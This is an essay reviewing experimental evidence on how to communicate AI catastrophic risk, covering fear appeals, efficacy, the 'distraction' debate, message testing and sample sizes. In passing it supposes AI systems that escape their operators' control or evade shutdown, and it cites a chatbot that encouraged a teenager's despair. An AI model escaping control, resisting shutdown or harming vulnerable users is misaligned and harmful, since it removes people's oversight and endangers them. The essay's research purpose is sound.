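Larger experiments with control groups show that warnings about AI can change opinions, though they did not compare rival arguments for catastrophe. In May 2024, researchers showed about 3,000 Americans a definition of AI. Two of the three groups also saw a mock news article of roughly 400 words. One group's article described AI's benefits for health, jobs, safety and education, and the other's described its risks in the same areas. On seven-point scales, the risk article lowered people's view of AI's effects by 0.80 points, and the benefit article raised it by 0.40. The risk article also increased support for federal regulation by 0.21 points, an effect size (d) of about 0.12, judging by the published p-value and group sizes.

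The risk article made people somewhat less confident that science can solve problems, a side effect that safety advocates may not want. It mostly covered present or near-term harms, so an article about extinction might produce different results. The researchers removed anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article, but the control group had no article to read. The remaining readers were therefore probably more patient than the control group, which weakens the benefit of random assignment.

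A single sentence has much less effect. *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* reports an earlier survey experiment that compared a hopeful sentence about AI with an ominous one that mentioned the end of humanity. Support for developing AI was 59% after the hopeful sentence, 55% after the ominous one and 58% with neither. Adding pictures of menacing film robots made no difference.

The best-designed test of a message about catastrophe itself is Hoes and Gilardi's *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), which reports three preregistered experiments with 10,800 participants. People saw news headlines about catastrophic risk, immediate harms or benefits. According to *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), the catastrophe headlines made people more concerned about catastrophic risk but no less concerned about current harms.

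Some communicators fear a backlash. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) argues that people "simply don't react well" to hearing about existential risk, partly because they avoid reminders of death. AI Impacts' expert-opinion argument did lower estimates of the risk, probably because of the low figure it quoted. Other one-sided warnings tended to raise estimates or concern, and readers of the "Doomsday" packet became more negative about AI's impact. But these studies mostly measured belief, and people can believe a warning and still avoid the subject afterward.

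### Why experienced communicators still need tests

Experienced communicators may not be able to pick the most persuasive argument without an experiment. In *Political practitioners poorly predict which messages persuade the public*, Broockman, Kalla and colleagues (2024) measured the effects of 172 messages on 21 political issues, then asked 1,524 practitioners to predict which had worked. The practitioners included people from campaigns, polling firms and advocacy organizations (Yale University, *Political pros no better than public in predicting which messages persuade*, 2024). They did barely better than chance, even those with more experience or expertise in the issue. Members of the public did about as well after the researchers adjusted for the public's tendency to overestimate how much any message persuades.

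In *Politicizing mask-wearing*, academics and behavioral science practitioners predicted the effects of seven pandemic messages more accurately than laypeople did, though all three groups overestimated them. The effects of messages about AI risk may be harder to predict, because the people who write them have usually spent years with arguments that their audience is meeting for the first time.

Asking people which message they prefer doesn't reliably show which one persuades them. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) note in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* that people's ratings of a message's persuasiveness rarely match how much it persuades. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) recommends moving from current problems to emerging ones and then to catastrophe, an order that both conservative and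 liberal groups responded well to. Those responses are limited evidence that the order persuades.

### Designing a better test

An organization deciding whether to warn people about misuse or about loss of control should randomly assign people to read one of the two warnings or a control text of similar length on an unrelated subject. If it already has a standard message, it should test that too. *The effects of short messages encouraging prevention behaviors*, a study from the pandemic, found that four messages all made people more willing to follow health guidelines than seeing no message did, but none consistently beat a standard public health message. If the researchers had only compared the messages with no message, they might have credited the wording with an effect that any reminder would have had.

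Studies need several versions of each argument, written by different people and using different examples. With only one text per argument, researchers can't tell whether a loss-of-control text failed because of the argument or because of a dull example. The low figure in AI Impacts' expert-opinion text creates this kind of problem. If three misuse texts all beat three loss-of-control texts, the difference is more likely to come from the arguments than from the way they were written.

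Before collecting data, the organization should preregister the test by publicly recording the main question, the planned analysis and the rules for excluding participants. Otherwise researchers can too easily find a winner afterward. If ten arguments have no effect and the researchers test each at the usual 5% threshold, the chance that at least one looks effective is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%, assuming the tests are independent. The organization should also retest any surprising winner. One of the pandemic messages seemed to beat the standard one, but the advantage disappeared when the same researchers repeated the study two weeks later.

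Rules for excluding participants must be the same for every group. In its experiments on AI bias, the FrameWorks Institute kept people on the message page for at least 30 seconds. This encourages reading and avoids excluding those who would have skipped ahead.

Tests should also measure how arguments hold up against rebuttals. A useful design randomly assigns readers to see the argument alone, the argument with an opponent's reply, or both plus an answer to the reply. An argument that raises concern a lot on its own but loses most of that effect after one objection may be worse than one with a smaller effect that lasts. The rebuttals should come from real critics, since communicators who write them will be tempted to make them weak.

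### Whether the effect lasts

None of the studies of AI arguments above followed people for weeks, so the best evidence on how long persuasion lasts comes from other political subjects. Chen and colleagues tried to persuade Americans that undocumented immigrants should qualify for in-state college tuition, using either a three-minute video of a teacher or a conversation with a chatbot. A placebo group watched an unrelated video. The teacher's video immediately raised support by 0.35 points on a five-point scale, and the chatbot raised it by 0.36. Five weeks later, a little over half of each effect remained (0.20 points for the video and 0.21 for the chatbot).

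That might not hold for AI. People have heard about immigration for years, while a first explanation of AI risk may be remembered because it is new or forgotten because nothing else in their lives reminds them of it. Both groups need a follow-up survey, since news about AI will affect the control group too.

Outside a survey, a campaign also has to get people's attention. Chen and colleagues estimated that conventional campaigning costs about $100 per person persuaded when the cost of getting attention is included. A video that is slightly less persuasive than an essay could still persuade more people if more people choose to watch it than read the essay.

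### How many people a test needs

Most of the tests of AI arguments were too small to rank them. For two equal groups, the number of people needed in each is approximately:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d² ≈ 15.7 ÷ d²

The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. The 0.84 gives the test 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting an effect of size d if it exists. Because d is squared, halving the effect quadruples the required sample size. The table applies the formula to a worry scale from 0 to 100 with a standard deviation of 25.

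| Effect size (d) | Difference in worry | People per group |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 15 points | 44 |
| 0.2 | 5 points | about 390 |
| 0.1 | 2.5 points | 1,570 |
| 0.05 | 1.25 points | 6,280 |

With about 45 readers per argument, AI Impacts' main round could reliably detect only differences of around 0.6 standard deviations, far larger than most messages produce. Its average shift was 1.3 points, or about 0.05 standard deviations if the standard deviation of estimates was 25 points. Adjusting for people's first answers reduces the required sample by 64% if their first and second answers have a correlation of 0.8. With that adjustment, 45 people per argument could reliably detect a difference of about 0.35 standard deviations, but most of the ten arguments would still be too close to tell apart.

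A study with a follow-up survey needs more people at the start. In the immigration experiment, about 66% of participants returned after five weeks. If an AI message began with a d of 0.2 and its effect faded at the same rate as in that experiment, the researchers would need about 1,200 people per group in the second survey, and so more than 1,800 in the first. Testing for polarization also requires more people. Detecting a difference of 0.2 between the message's effects on two equally large political camps takes four times the usual sample, or about 1,570 people per group.

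Many organizations can afford samples of this size. Wilson paid $125.71 for 80 online participants, or about $1.57 each. At that rate, a test with two groups of 390 would cost about $1,200, and one with two groups of 1,570 about $4,900. Longer texts and follow-ups would cost more.

Finding the best of several good messages is hard because the differences between them are usually small. *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) analyzed 617 advertisements that American campaigns had tested on more than 500,000 people. In the 2018 races, the average advertisement changed vote choice by 2.3 percentage points, and a typical difference between advertisements was about 1.5 points, or 0.03 standard deviations. A test needs about 17,400 people per group to reliably detect a difference that small. Common theories about tone, emotion or new facts did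 little to predict which advertisements worked best, and what worked in 2018 often failed in 2020.

Hewitt and colleagues calculate that it can be worth spending more than 10% of the media budget on experiments for a campaign that will show its advertisement to millions. A small group preparing a talk for a few hundred people can't justify that, but it can still test whether each argument is more persuasive than an unrelated text and remains persuasive after a rebuttal. It can then choose the most accurate of the arguments that pass.

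## Choosing between catastrophe and present harms

Even a well-tested argument for catastrophic risk may be a poor way to open a conversation. Listeners may care more about their jobs or their children, and some critics think talk of extinction does damage by drawing attention away from the harm AI is already doing. A communicator needs to know which subjects make people want to act, and whether warning them about one danger makes them neglect another.

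### Which subjects people find compelling

The most direct comparison is a MaxDiff test by the agency Blue State, the think tank Centre for Future Generations, and the Seismic Foundation, which works to engage the public with AI risk. In October 2025 they tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans to find out which would make people most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. There were three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each respondent answered 15 questions, each with four randomly chosen messages.

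In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children, and messages about existential risk did worst. Existential risk was the worst or second-worst theme in most demographic groups, and it came only fourth among 18- to 24-year-olds. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, especially with Trump voters and the oldest respondents. Since a weapon that kills millions is also a catastrophe, the results are stronger evidence against leading with extinction than against leading with catastrophe in general.

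Each message appeared about 3,500 times, so chance probably had little effect on the order of these 18 texts. The order of the themes is much less certain, because it could change if someone else wrote the messages. Mental health scored badly largely because of one message, in which the speaker says an AI therapist made them doubt what was real. Respondents picked the other two mental health messages as most compelling about as often as they picked them as least compelling. The paper argues that theme mattered more than style, since messages about jobs and children did well regardless of framing, but it tested only three messages about extinction, a small sample of the possible ones.

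As in any MaxDiff test, the scores are relative, and a message that people find compelling may not change their minds. In a March 2024 experiment on jobs, the winning theme, for example, researchers randomly assigned Americans to read that job-threatening AI would arrive in 2026, 2030 or 2060, or to read no date. People who expected it soon were not significantly more alarmed than those who expected it later, according to UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI*. The experiment varied only the date, so a different message about jobs might still work. But the Seismic Foundation's focus groups also give reason for doubt, because participants cared deeply about jobs yet rarely connected the threat to politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

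The organizations behind the MaxDiff test favor the strategy that its results support. In their paper, they first explain why they expect extinction messages to fail, then present the test as confirmation. Their explanation relies partly on terror management theory, which holds that people defend themselves against reminders of death, though they concede that no direct experimental evidence shows the theory applies to AI. The ranking may still be right, but people who believe in warning about extinction might have written stronger messages about it. A fairer test would let advocates of each theme write its messages.

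Opinion has also changed since October 2025. By March 2026, AI was quickly becoming more important to Americans, according to Blue Rose Research's *Research on AI Data Centers, Costs, & Pollution* (2026). Extinction might still come last in a repeat of the MaxDiff test now, but we can't tell from the 2025 result.

### The claim that extinction is a distraction

In 2023, an editorial in the journal *Nature* told readers to "stop talking about tomorrow’s AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar* (Price, 2024) criticizes this position. People who agree with the editorial often suspect the motives behind warnings about AI catastrophe. A company that says its product could end the world is also advertising how powerful the product is. While politicians debate extinction, the company may face fewer questions about biased hiring software or the use of personal data.

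Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, set this out as a formal argument. Its first premise is that talk of existential risk has four effects:

- It increases hype and investment.
- Technology executives dominate policy debates while arguing for self-regulation.
- AI companies steer public discussion toward future risks.
- Politicians concentrate their proposals on future systems.

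The second premise is that these effects distract from the harm AI does today. The conclusion follows if both premises are true, so the dispute is about the facts.

The claim also has a psychological version, based on the "finite pool of worry", an idea that Elke Weber and other researchers used to explain why concern about the environment rises and falls. If people can only worry so much, concern about climate change should fall when a recession or a war gives them something else to worry about. For AI, the idea predicts that someone who starts worrying about extinction will worry less about bias or job loss. *Cross-crisis effects of COVID-19 on air pollution risk perception and mental stress* contrasts this idea with the rival hypothesis that worry spreads, so that fear of one risk makes people more anxious about others.

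The COVID-19 pandemic tested whether a new threat makes people take an existing one less seriously. *Effect of "finite pool of worry" and COVID-19 on UK climate change* (Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues, 2021) surveyed the same 1,858 UK residents in April 2019 and June 2020. On three of four measures, their view of how serious climate change is did not change significantly, and on the fourth it fell by only 0.10 points on a five-point scale. Climate change did get less attention on Twitter, where the share of British tweets that mentioned "climate" fell by more than half, from 0.145% to 0.064%.

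That study had no comparison group unaffected by the pandemic, and the climate protests of 2019 may have offset some loss of concern. Earlier research did find that the 2008 recession displaced worry about the climate. *Climate Anxiety in Perspective*, a review of research on young people's mental health, calls the overall evidence mixed.

People who worry a lot about one AI problem seem to worry more about others too. When Clearer Thinking, which publishes psychological research and tools, asked people about 16 AI concerns, a single underlying factor accounted for about half of the variation in their answers. But the survey compared different people at one moment, so it can't show how a warning about extinction affects a person's other worries.

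### Testing distraction directly

Hoes and Gilardi tested this in three experiments between February and June 2024, with 3,000 Americans in the first, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in the second, and 4,800 Americans in the third. Participants in the treatment groups saw five headlines with short introductions about existential risks, immediate risks or benefits. To keep the style uniform, the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*. A control group saw no headlines.

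The first study asked people to rate AI's "capability" to cause various harms. Hoes and Gilardi realized that this question mixed up how likely a harm was with how bad it would be, so the second study asked about likelihood and impact separately. The third study asked about all three. The table shows how the existential-risk headlines changed people's answers compared with the control group. The P-values are adjusted because the researchers tested many hypotheses (69 across the three studies), and the usual threshold for statistical significance is 0.05.

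| Outcome | Study | Scale | Difference in points | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
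| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

If extinction headlines distracted people from immediate harms, the differences for those harms should be negative. The only negative difference is a 0.42-point fall in perceived impact in Study 2. It narrowly misses significance after adjustment but would have been clearly significant without it. The fall is also plausible, since a biased algorithm may seem less serious to someone who has just read about human extinction.

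Study 3 gives good reason to doubt that result. It had more participants, and each rated every statement about immediate harm, rather than one chosen at random as in Study 2. It found a small, non-significant rise. Judging by the published P-value, the true effect in Study 3 probably lies between a fall of about 0.2 points and a rise of about 0.4, so the headlines may have distracted participants slightly, but probably not as much as Study 2 suggested. However, half of the participants in Study 2 were British, while all those in Study 3 were American, so the headlines may have affected people in the two countries differently.

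The impact question may not have worked well. People rated the potential impact of existential risks about the same as that of immediate risks, even though existential risks could end humanity. Many respondents probably used the scale to express general concern.

The experiments therefore provide strong evidence against a large, immediate loss of concern about present harms. They provide weaker evidence about priorities, because people can rate every danger as serious, but someone with one evening to volunteer or $50 to donate has to choose. Participants also answered just after reading a few headlines, which is very different from hearing about extinction for years.

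### News space, funding and lawmakers' time

Institutions could neglect present harms even if the public doesn't, because editors have limited pages, foundations have limited budgets, and legislatures can pass only so many bills in a session. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* therefore treats it as an open question whether catastrophe risk distracts from present harms, and cites the argument that influential policy agendas can leave documented harms in a "visibility gap".

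News coverage of AI has given relatively little space to existential risk. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) analyzed 16,312 English-language articles that reported harms or risks of AI, published in 27 countries between January 2022 and October 2024. About 51% covered societal risks such as job loss and political manipulation, 33% covered legal and rights issues such as privacy and discrimination, and 7% covered existential risk. These shares are uncertain because an AI model classified the articles, and it put about 15% of a hand-checked sample of reported harms into plainly wrong categories. Such errors are still far too small to explain the gap between existential risk and the other two categories.

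*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), a six-country study by the same researchers, found that 20% of American articles on AI harms covered safety failures and limitations. This doesn't contradict the lower figure, because that category includes chatbots with weak safeguards as well as threats to humanity.

Even as a small share of coverage, stories about extinction could have displaced other stories. They may have taken space from upbeat product coverage instead of from stories about bias, because the space for AI risk isn't fixed. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) found that the share of AI articles containing language about danger rose from 37.7% to 44.8% after ChatGPT's release.

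There is less evidence on funding. In August 2023, a few months after prominent scientists and executives had warned of extinction, the Ford Foundation gave $1.33 million over three years to the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI. The foundation's 2021 grant to the group had been $0.57 million over five years. In November 2023, ten American philanthropies promised more than $200 million for work focused on present harms. These examples make a sudden collapse in funding for such work implausible, but nobody knows what the same donors would have given without the extinction warnings.

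Swoboda and colleagues argue that lawmakers still address present harms. In 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and job displacement. The UK's AI Safety Summit that year emphasized existential risk, but Swoboda and colleagues think that was reasonable for an international meeting about a global problem.

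The California example is weaker than it looks, because legislators spend time on a bill even if the governor vetoes it. A few prominent decisions also can't show what staff and committees would otherwise have worked on. One of the paper's seven authors works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extinction risk. Still, proponents of the distraction argument have not produced better evidence, and Swoboda and colleagues concede that some trade-offs are real. For example, removing biased material from training data may reduce discrimination but do nothing about loss of control.

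Whether such a trade-off is a mistake depends on how large the catastrophic risk is. Price argues that the worse a possible outcome is, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it. Moving some attention from bias to extinction is sensible if AI has a real chance of killing everyone. Calling extinction risk a "distraction" assumes that this chance is negligible, in which case any attention to it would be wasted.

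### What to lead with

Leading with catastrophe makes sense for communicators who want to inform people. If only about 7% of articles on AI's harms mention existential risk, many people have probably never heard a serious version of the argument. It also makes sense for those who want strict limits on the most capable systems, since job loss alone is a weak reason for such limits. The experiments suggest that warning people about catastrophe won't make them care much less about present harms.

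The case for starting with catastrophe is weaker when the goal is to mobilize people. Extinction came last in the MaxDiff test, and most voters in Jain's poll who thought extinction likely did not list AI among their top issues. A communicator who still wants to start with catastrophe could talk about weapons, which did better than extinction.

Communicators who lead with present harms start with something people already care about. In the Seismic Foundation's June 2025 survey of five countries, 57% were concerned about AI's effect on jobs and 60% about its effect on relationships. Real cases seem to attract particular interest. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* reports that Google searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until August 2025, when they rose during coverage of teenage suicides linked to chatbots.

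The paper suggests that public anger over such cases could lead to rules that also reduce catastrophic risk, such as safety testing before release, independent audits and legal liability. It compares this to how separate worries about air quality, wildlife and energy merged into environmental policy. But it notes that a campaign might win only age limits for chatbots, which would do nothing about a system that evades shutdown. Nobody has shown that concern about jobs leads to concern about catastrophe, and Hoes and Gilardi's article tests only whether attention to catastrophe distracts people from present harms. A campaign that hides its main concern may also be dishonest.

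Starting with present harms and then moving to catastrophe could combine the strengths of both. Conservative and liberal focus groups responded well to that order in Engagious' dial tests, where support for regulation did not depend on fear of catastrophe. The two risks need to be linked by a shared cause, or the second will sound like a change of subject. For example, a speaker could begin with a chatbot that encouraged a teenager's despair although its developer never intended it to, then explain that developers also struggle to predict and correct far more capable systems.

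Job loss is a harder place to start, because AI can replace workers while doing exactly what its makers want. Dependence on AI is a more natural link between jobs and catastrophe. A company that hands its accounts, hiring and planning to AI may have no staff left who can do the work or notice when the system starts doing it wrong. The same could happen to a government. This argument takes longer to explain than either subject alone, so it suits a talk or an article better than a headline. If a journalist quotes only the first half, readers won't learn about the catastrophe risk.

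## Using fear, hope and a sense that action can work

Any warning about AI catastrophe may frighten people, and frightened people don't always act. The Minnesota truck driver who thought of *Terminator* saw a danger and concluded there was nothing to do about it. Psychologists have studied reactions like this since the 1950s, mostly with messages about smoking, disease and road safety. They use the term "fear appeal" for a message that tries to persuade people by warning of a threat.

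### How fear leads to action or avoidance

Kim Witte, a communication researcher, published the extended parallel process model in 1992 to explain why the same threat makes some people act and others avoid thinking about it. In this model, a listener makes two judgments, one after the other.

The listener first judges the threat, meaning how severe the harm would be and how likely it is to affect them. Someone who thinks an AI takeover is impossible, or a problem for the next century, ignores the rest of the message.

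If the threat seems real, the listener becomes afraid and judges whether the proposed response would work and whether they could carry it out. When a message doesn't address these questions, people rely on their experience and existing beliefs.

The outcome depends on the answers. *Vaccine Perceptions Outweigh Emotional Flow in Predicting HPV Vaccination Intentions*, a study of college students, describes the two possible outcomes as danger control and fear control, and gives looking for information and planning to act as examples of danger control. In fear control, people manage the feeling instead, by avoiding the subject, playing down the risk or rejecting the message.

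Suppose two people hear the same warning about loss of control. One thinks a law could make companies test their systems properly, and calls a senator. The other thinks nothing can stop the companies, and changes the subject. According to the model, frightening the second person more will only make them want to avoid the topic more.

Under the model, a person who dismisses AI extinction as "science fiction" may never have found the threat believable, or may have found it frightening and pushed it away. The first person needs better evidence of the danger, while the second needs to hear about an action that would help.

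### How much efficacy matters

*A meta-analysis of fear appeals* (Witte and Allen, 2000) pooled the early experiments and found that strong fear combined with high efficacy changed behavior the most, but that fear also produced defensive reactions such as avoidance. In *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals* (Bigsby and Albarracín, 2022), telling people that the recommended action works had an effect (d) of 0.34 on intentions and 0.26 on behavior, and telling them that they could carry it out had almost identical effects (0.35 and 0.25).

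*Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) is the largest analysis, covering 127 articles and 27,372 people. It combines attitudes, intentions and behavior into one measure. Frightening messages had an average effect of 0.29 standard deviations compared with milder messages or none, so the average person who saw one ended up closer to its position than about 61% of the comparison group. The table shows how the effect varied with the message's content.

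| Feature of the frightening message | d with it | d without it | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any efficacy statement | 0.43 | 0.21 | Tannenbaum and colleagues |
| Asks for a single action, not a repeated one | 0.43 | 0.21 | Tannenbaum and colleagues |
| Says the response works | 0.35 | 0.18 | Bigsby and Albarracín |
| Says people can carry it out | 0.29 | 0.31 | Bigsby and Albarracín |

The last row doesn't fit Witte's model, in which people need both kinds of efficacy. But only one of the 84 manuscripts that Bigsby and Albarracín analyzed varied the two kinds separately, so it's too early to conclude that telling people they are capable doesn't help.

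These comparisons are also between different studies, so messages with efficacy statements may have been better in other ways. Bigsby and Albarracín therefore looked separately at 15 manuscripts in which researchers varied efficacy within the same experiment. Efficacy information raised intentions and behavior, with an effect size of 0.79, which is large. The effect may be smaller for a communicator who simply adds a response, because some comparison messages actively cast doubt on the response, and the comparisons averaged only about 114 people.

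Researchers still disagree about whether fear without efficacy backfires, leaving people further from the message's position than if they had never heard it, or merely persuades less. The 0.21 in the table supports the second view, as does an antismoking experiment by Wong and Cappella that Tannenbaum and colleagues included. In that experiment, a stronger threat had no effect on intentions without efficacy information (d = −0.01) and a large effect with it (0.81).

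Critics of fear appeals cite a stricter 2013 meta-analysis by Peters, Ruiter and Kok. It covered six studies and found that threat had an effect only when the audience's efficacy was high, according to the University of Waterloo's *Fear Appeals in Health Communication Campaigns*. In 2018 Kok and colleagues argued again that fear works only in very rare cases. *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors* lists seven published comments in response.

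The two sides are partly talking about different audiences. A message that doesn't mention efficacy can still reach people who already feel capable. Most people who read a frightening leaflet about tetanus know that a vaccine exists, but most people who read about AI takeover know of no equivalent. A closer parallel to AI is a message that describes the response as useless or difficult. Bigsby and Albarracín found an effect of 0.23 for "useless" messages and 0.09 for "difficult" ones, and the second could easily be zero. These figures come from only 17 and 10 comparisons, but they suggest that an AI warning that offers no hope is more likely to have little effect than to turn people against its message.

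Making a message more frightening doesn't seem to make up for failing to tell people what they can do. In the 21 samples that compared high with moderate levels of fear, the difference was −0.05, which is practically zero. Much of this research also measures only what people say they will do. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* reviewed 54 articles and found only one that measured behavior. In that study, adding a fear appeal to a flipchart about tetanus did not change how many people got vaccinated.

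### Fear and hope in warnings about AI

The closest test for AI is a master's dissertation from the University of Oxford. Its author, Johanna, randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to read one of three articles or to join a control group. All three explained that future AI systems might cause a catastrophe through misuse or misalignment. The fear article covered only the risks, the hope article emphasized promising efforts to reduce them, and the mixed article moved from fear to hope.

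| Outcome | Effect of the articles | Reactions linked to the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived existential risk | Fear raised it most, then mixed, then hope | Fear and finding the article credible raised it |
| Support for a federal AI regulator | All three raised it, with no significant difference between them | Fear, credibility and believing that regulation would work raised it |
| Support for a six-month pause | Fear raised it most | Fear raised it, hope lowered it |
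| Intention to read or talk about AI risk | Fear and hope both raised it slightly | Strong emotion of either kind raised it |

On a seven-point scale, 9% of people who read the fear article rated existential risk from AI "extremely high", compared with 2% of the control group. They were also a third as likely as the control group to rate it "extremely low". But readers found the fear article less credible, which offset part of its effect.

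Support for regulation was highest after the hope article, though its lead over the other two could be due to chance. Johanna attributes the lead at least partly to credibility and to readers' stronger belief that regulation would work. That belief is a form of response efficacy, so the result fits Witte's model. The hope article seems to have had the opposite effect on support for a pause, perhaps because a pause looks less necessary after reading that researchers are making progress. Campaigns for a pause and for a regulator may therefore need different articles.

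The main weakness is that there was only one article for each emotion, as a commenter from the Existential Risk Observatory pointed out. The hope article differed in content as well as mood because it told readers about solutions. That information might have caused its effect even if nobody felt hopeful.

The third column of the table is weaker evidence than the second. Johanna assigned the articles at random but only measured how readers felt and what they believed afterward. People who already wanted regulation may have been more willing to say it would work. Johanna also warns that the study tested too many things without firm hypotheses. A better experiment would separately vary how strong the threat is and whether the text includes a response, with several texts for each combination.

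### Do reminders of death make people defensive?

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* makes the more sweeping claim that much of the public may be "constitutionally incapable" of engaging with warnings of extinction because such warnings remind them of death. The claim draws on terror management theory, which psychologists proposed in 1986. According to the theory, people cope with knowing they will die by believing in a culture whose values give life a purpose beyond survival, and by feeling that they live up to those values. A reminder of death should therefore make them defend their existing beliefs. If so, a title like *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* would put readers on the defensive before they reached the argument.

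In a typical experiment, some participants write about their own death and others write about something else. Everyone then rates two essay writers, one who praises the United States and one who criticizes it. Those who wrote about death are expected to prefer the patriotic writer more strongly. A 2010 meta-analysis by Burke and colleagues put the average effect of reminders of death at 0.82, which is very large for psychology.

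In *Many Labs 4*, by Klein, Vitiello and Ratliff, 21 American labs repeated an influential 1994 experiment of this kind with more than 2,200 participants. About half of the labs followed a procedure developed with the original researchers' advice, and the rest designed their own from the published article. Neither group found the effect. The pooled estimate was 0.07, with a 95% interval from −0.03 to 0.17.

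The timing may have affected the results, because the labs collected data between September 2016 and May 2017, around Donald Trump's first election. At least one of the original researchers said they would not have run the study then. But *Mortality salience effects fail to replicate in traditional and novel measures* also failed to find an effect on patriotism among 101 Norwegians and 784 Americans. Bayesian Spectacles' *A Bayesian Multiverse Analysis of Many Labs 4* analyzed the data from the 21 labs in many ways, and most of the analyses gave evidence against the effect.

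Reminders of death do bring death-related thoughts to mind. In a study run by 22 labs across 11 countries, Rife, Lambert and colleagues (2025), in *Registered Replication Report*, had participants complete word fragments such as "COFF_ _". People who had just written about their own death produced more words like "coffin". But the next step in the theory, that people then retreat into their existing beliefs, has failed to replicate.

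Studies of fear appeals provide more direct evidence, since 89 of the 248 samples in Tannenbaum and colleagues' analysis saw a message that used the word "death". The researchers tested three predictions about these messages from terror management theory and found support for none. However, they counted two effects as different only if their 95% intervals didn't overlap, which is stricter than the usual test. When researchers measured the outcome on the same day, the effect was 0.16 for messages that mentioned death and 0.34 for those that didn't. Judging by the published intervals, a gap that large would occur by chance about one time in fifty.

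Mentioning death may therefore weaken a message at first, although the messages also covered different topics, which could explain the gap. The messages that mentioned death still persuaded people. The AI evidence is similar. Readers of Johanna's fear article became more willing to read about the risk and discuss it, and most people who changed their estimates at the Harvard event moved toward the speaker's view. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* itself credits *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war, with influencing opinion and policy. Extinction messages may still be a poor way to mobilize people, as the MaxDiff test suggested, but probably not because people are unable to think about death.

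### Sharing a warning is easier than acting on it

The effect of fear also depends on what the speaker wants people to do. *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues, 2024) tested 11 interventions on 59,440 people in 63 countries. One group saw "doom and gloom" messages about the consequences of climate change, while a control group read a passage of literature. Participants then rated their belief in climate change and their support for climate policies, and said whether they would share a post about cutting emissions by eating less meat and dairy. Finally, they could complete up to eight pages of a tedious number-checking task, and the researchers had a tree planted for each page completed.

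The frightening messages raised willingness to share the post by 12.1%, more than any other intervention, and raised it even among climate skeptics. But readers of those messages planted fewer trees than the control group. Among people whose belief in climate change was low to moderate, the messages also reduced support for climate policy.

Some interventions may have reduced tree planting by making participants feel helpless, since planting a tree may seem pointless to someone who has just read about a global disaster. These interventions also took the longest, so participants may have had less time or patience left. The task left little room for any intervention to increase planting, since 53% of the control group completed all eight pages. The study is therefore good evidence that fear gets people to pass a message on, but weaker evidence that it makes them passive.

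The result among doubters may matter more for AI than for climate change. Belief in climate change averaged about 86 on a 100-point scale, and far fewer people are convinced that AI could cause extinction. If doubters react to AI warnings in the same way, a frightening post could spread widely and still reduce support for a policy. Nobody seems to have tested this.

*Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change* (Sinclair, Cosme and colleagues, 2025) complicates the advice to tell people that action can work. It compared 17 interventions in an American experiment with 7,624 adults. The one that most increased intentions to act asked people to imagine living through a bad future that action on climate change could have prevented. It made them more afraid and angrier, but it did not raise their estimates of how much climate-friendly actions help. Facts about the impact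 of those actions raised the estimates without increasing intentions.

People may therefore need a reason to care before information about solutions helps. The imagined disaster was also preventable, so the exercise may have implied that action could work, even without giving figures. The second most effective intervention was writing a letter to a child, to be read years later, about one's efforts to leave a habitable planet. It raised anger, hope and determination together, which suggests that communicators can alarm and encourage people at the same time. Both results concern intentions, though, and the experiment did not check whether people acted on them.

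### Why efficacy is harder to offer for AI than for smoking

Smokers who quit lower their own risk of cancer, whatever other smokers do. Doctors know roughly how much quitting helps because they have followed many people who quit. Antismoking campaigns can therefore truthfully promise smokers that they will benefit from their own decision to quit.

People can't reduce their own risk of an AI catastrophe by changing their personal habits. Giving up chatbots, for example, would not protect anyone from a system that escapes its operators' control. Companies and governments, some of them in other countries, make the decisions that matter, and an individual can only help to influence them. Climate communicators face a similar difficulty. Sinclair and colleagues note that people can't easily see the effect of their own actions on a problem that requires collective action, and may decide that their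 contribution is insignificant.

Someone who calls a legislator has to believe that several things will happen in turn. Suppose the caller gives each of four steps a 50% chance, provided the earlier ones succeed: enough legislators listen, they pass a good law, companies obey it, and the law's safeguards work. The chance that all four happen is 0.5⁴, or about 6%, and one more call raises it only slightly.

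The last link is especially weak, because nobody has shown that any safeguard can reliably control a system more capable than people. Success would also be hard to recognize. If no catastrophe happens, people won't know whether the safeguards prevented it or the danger was never real.

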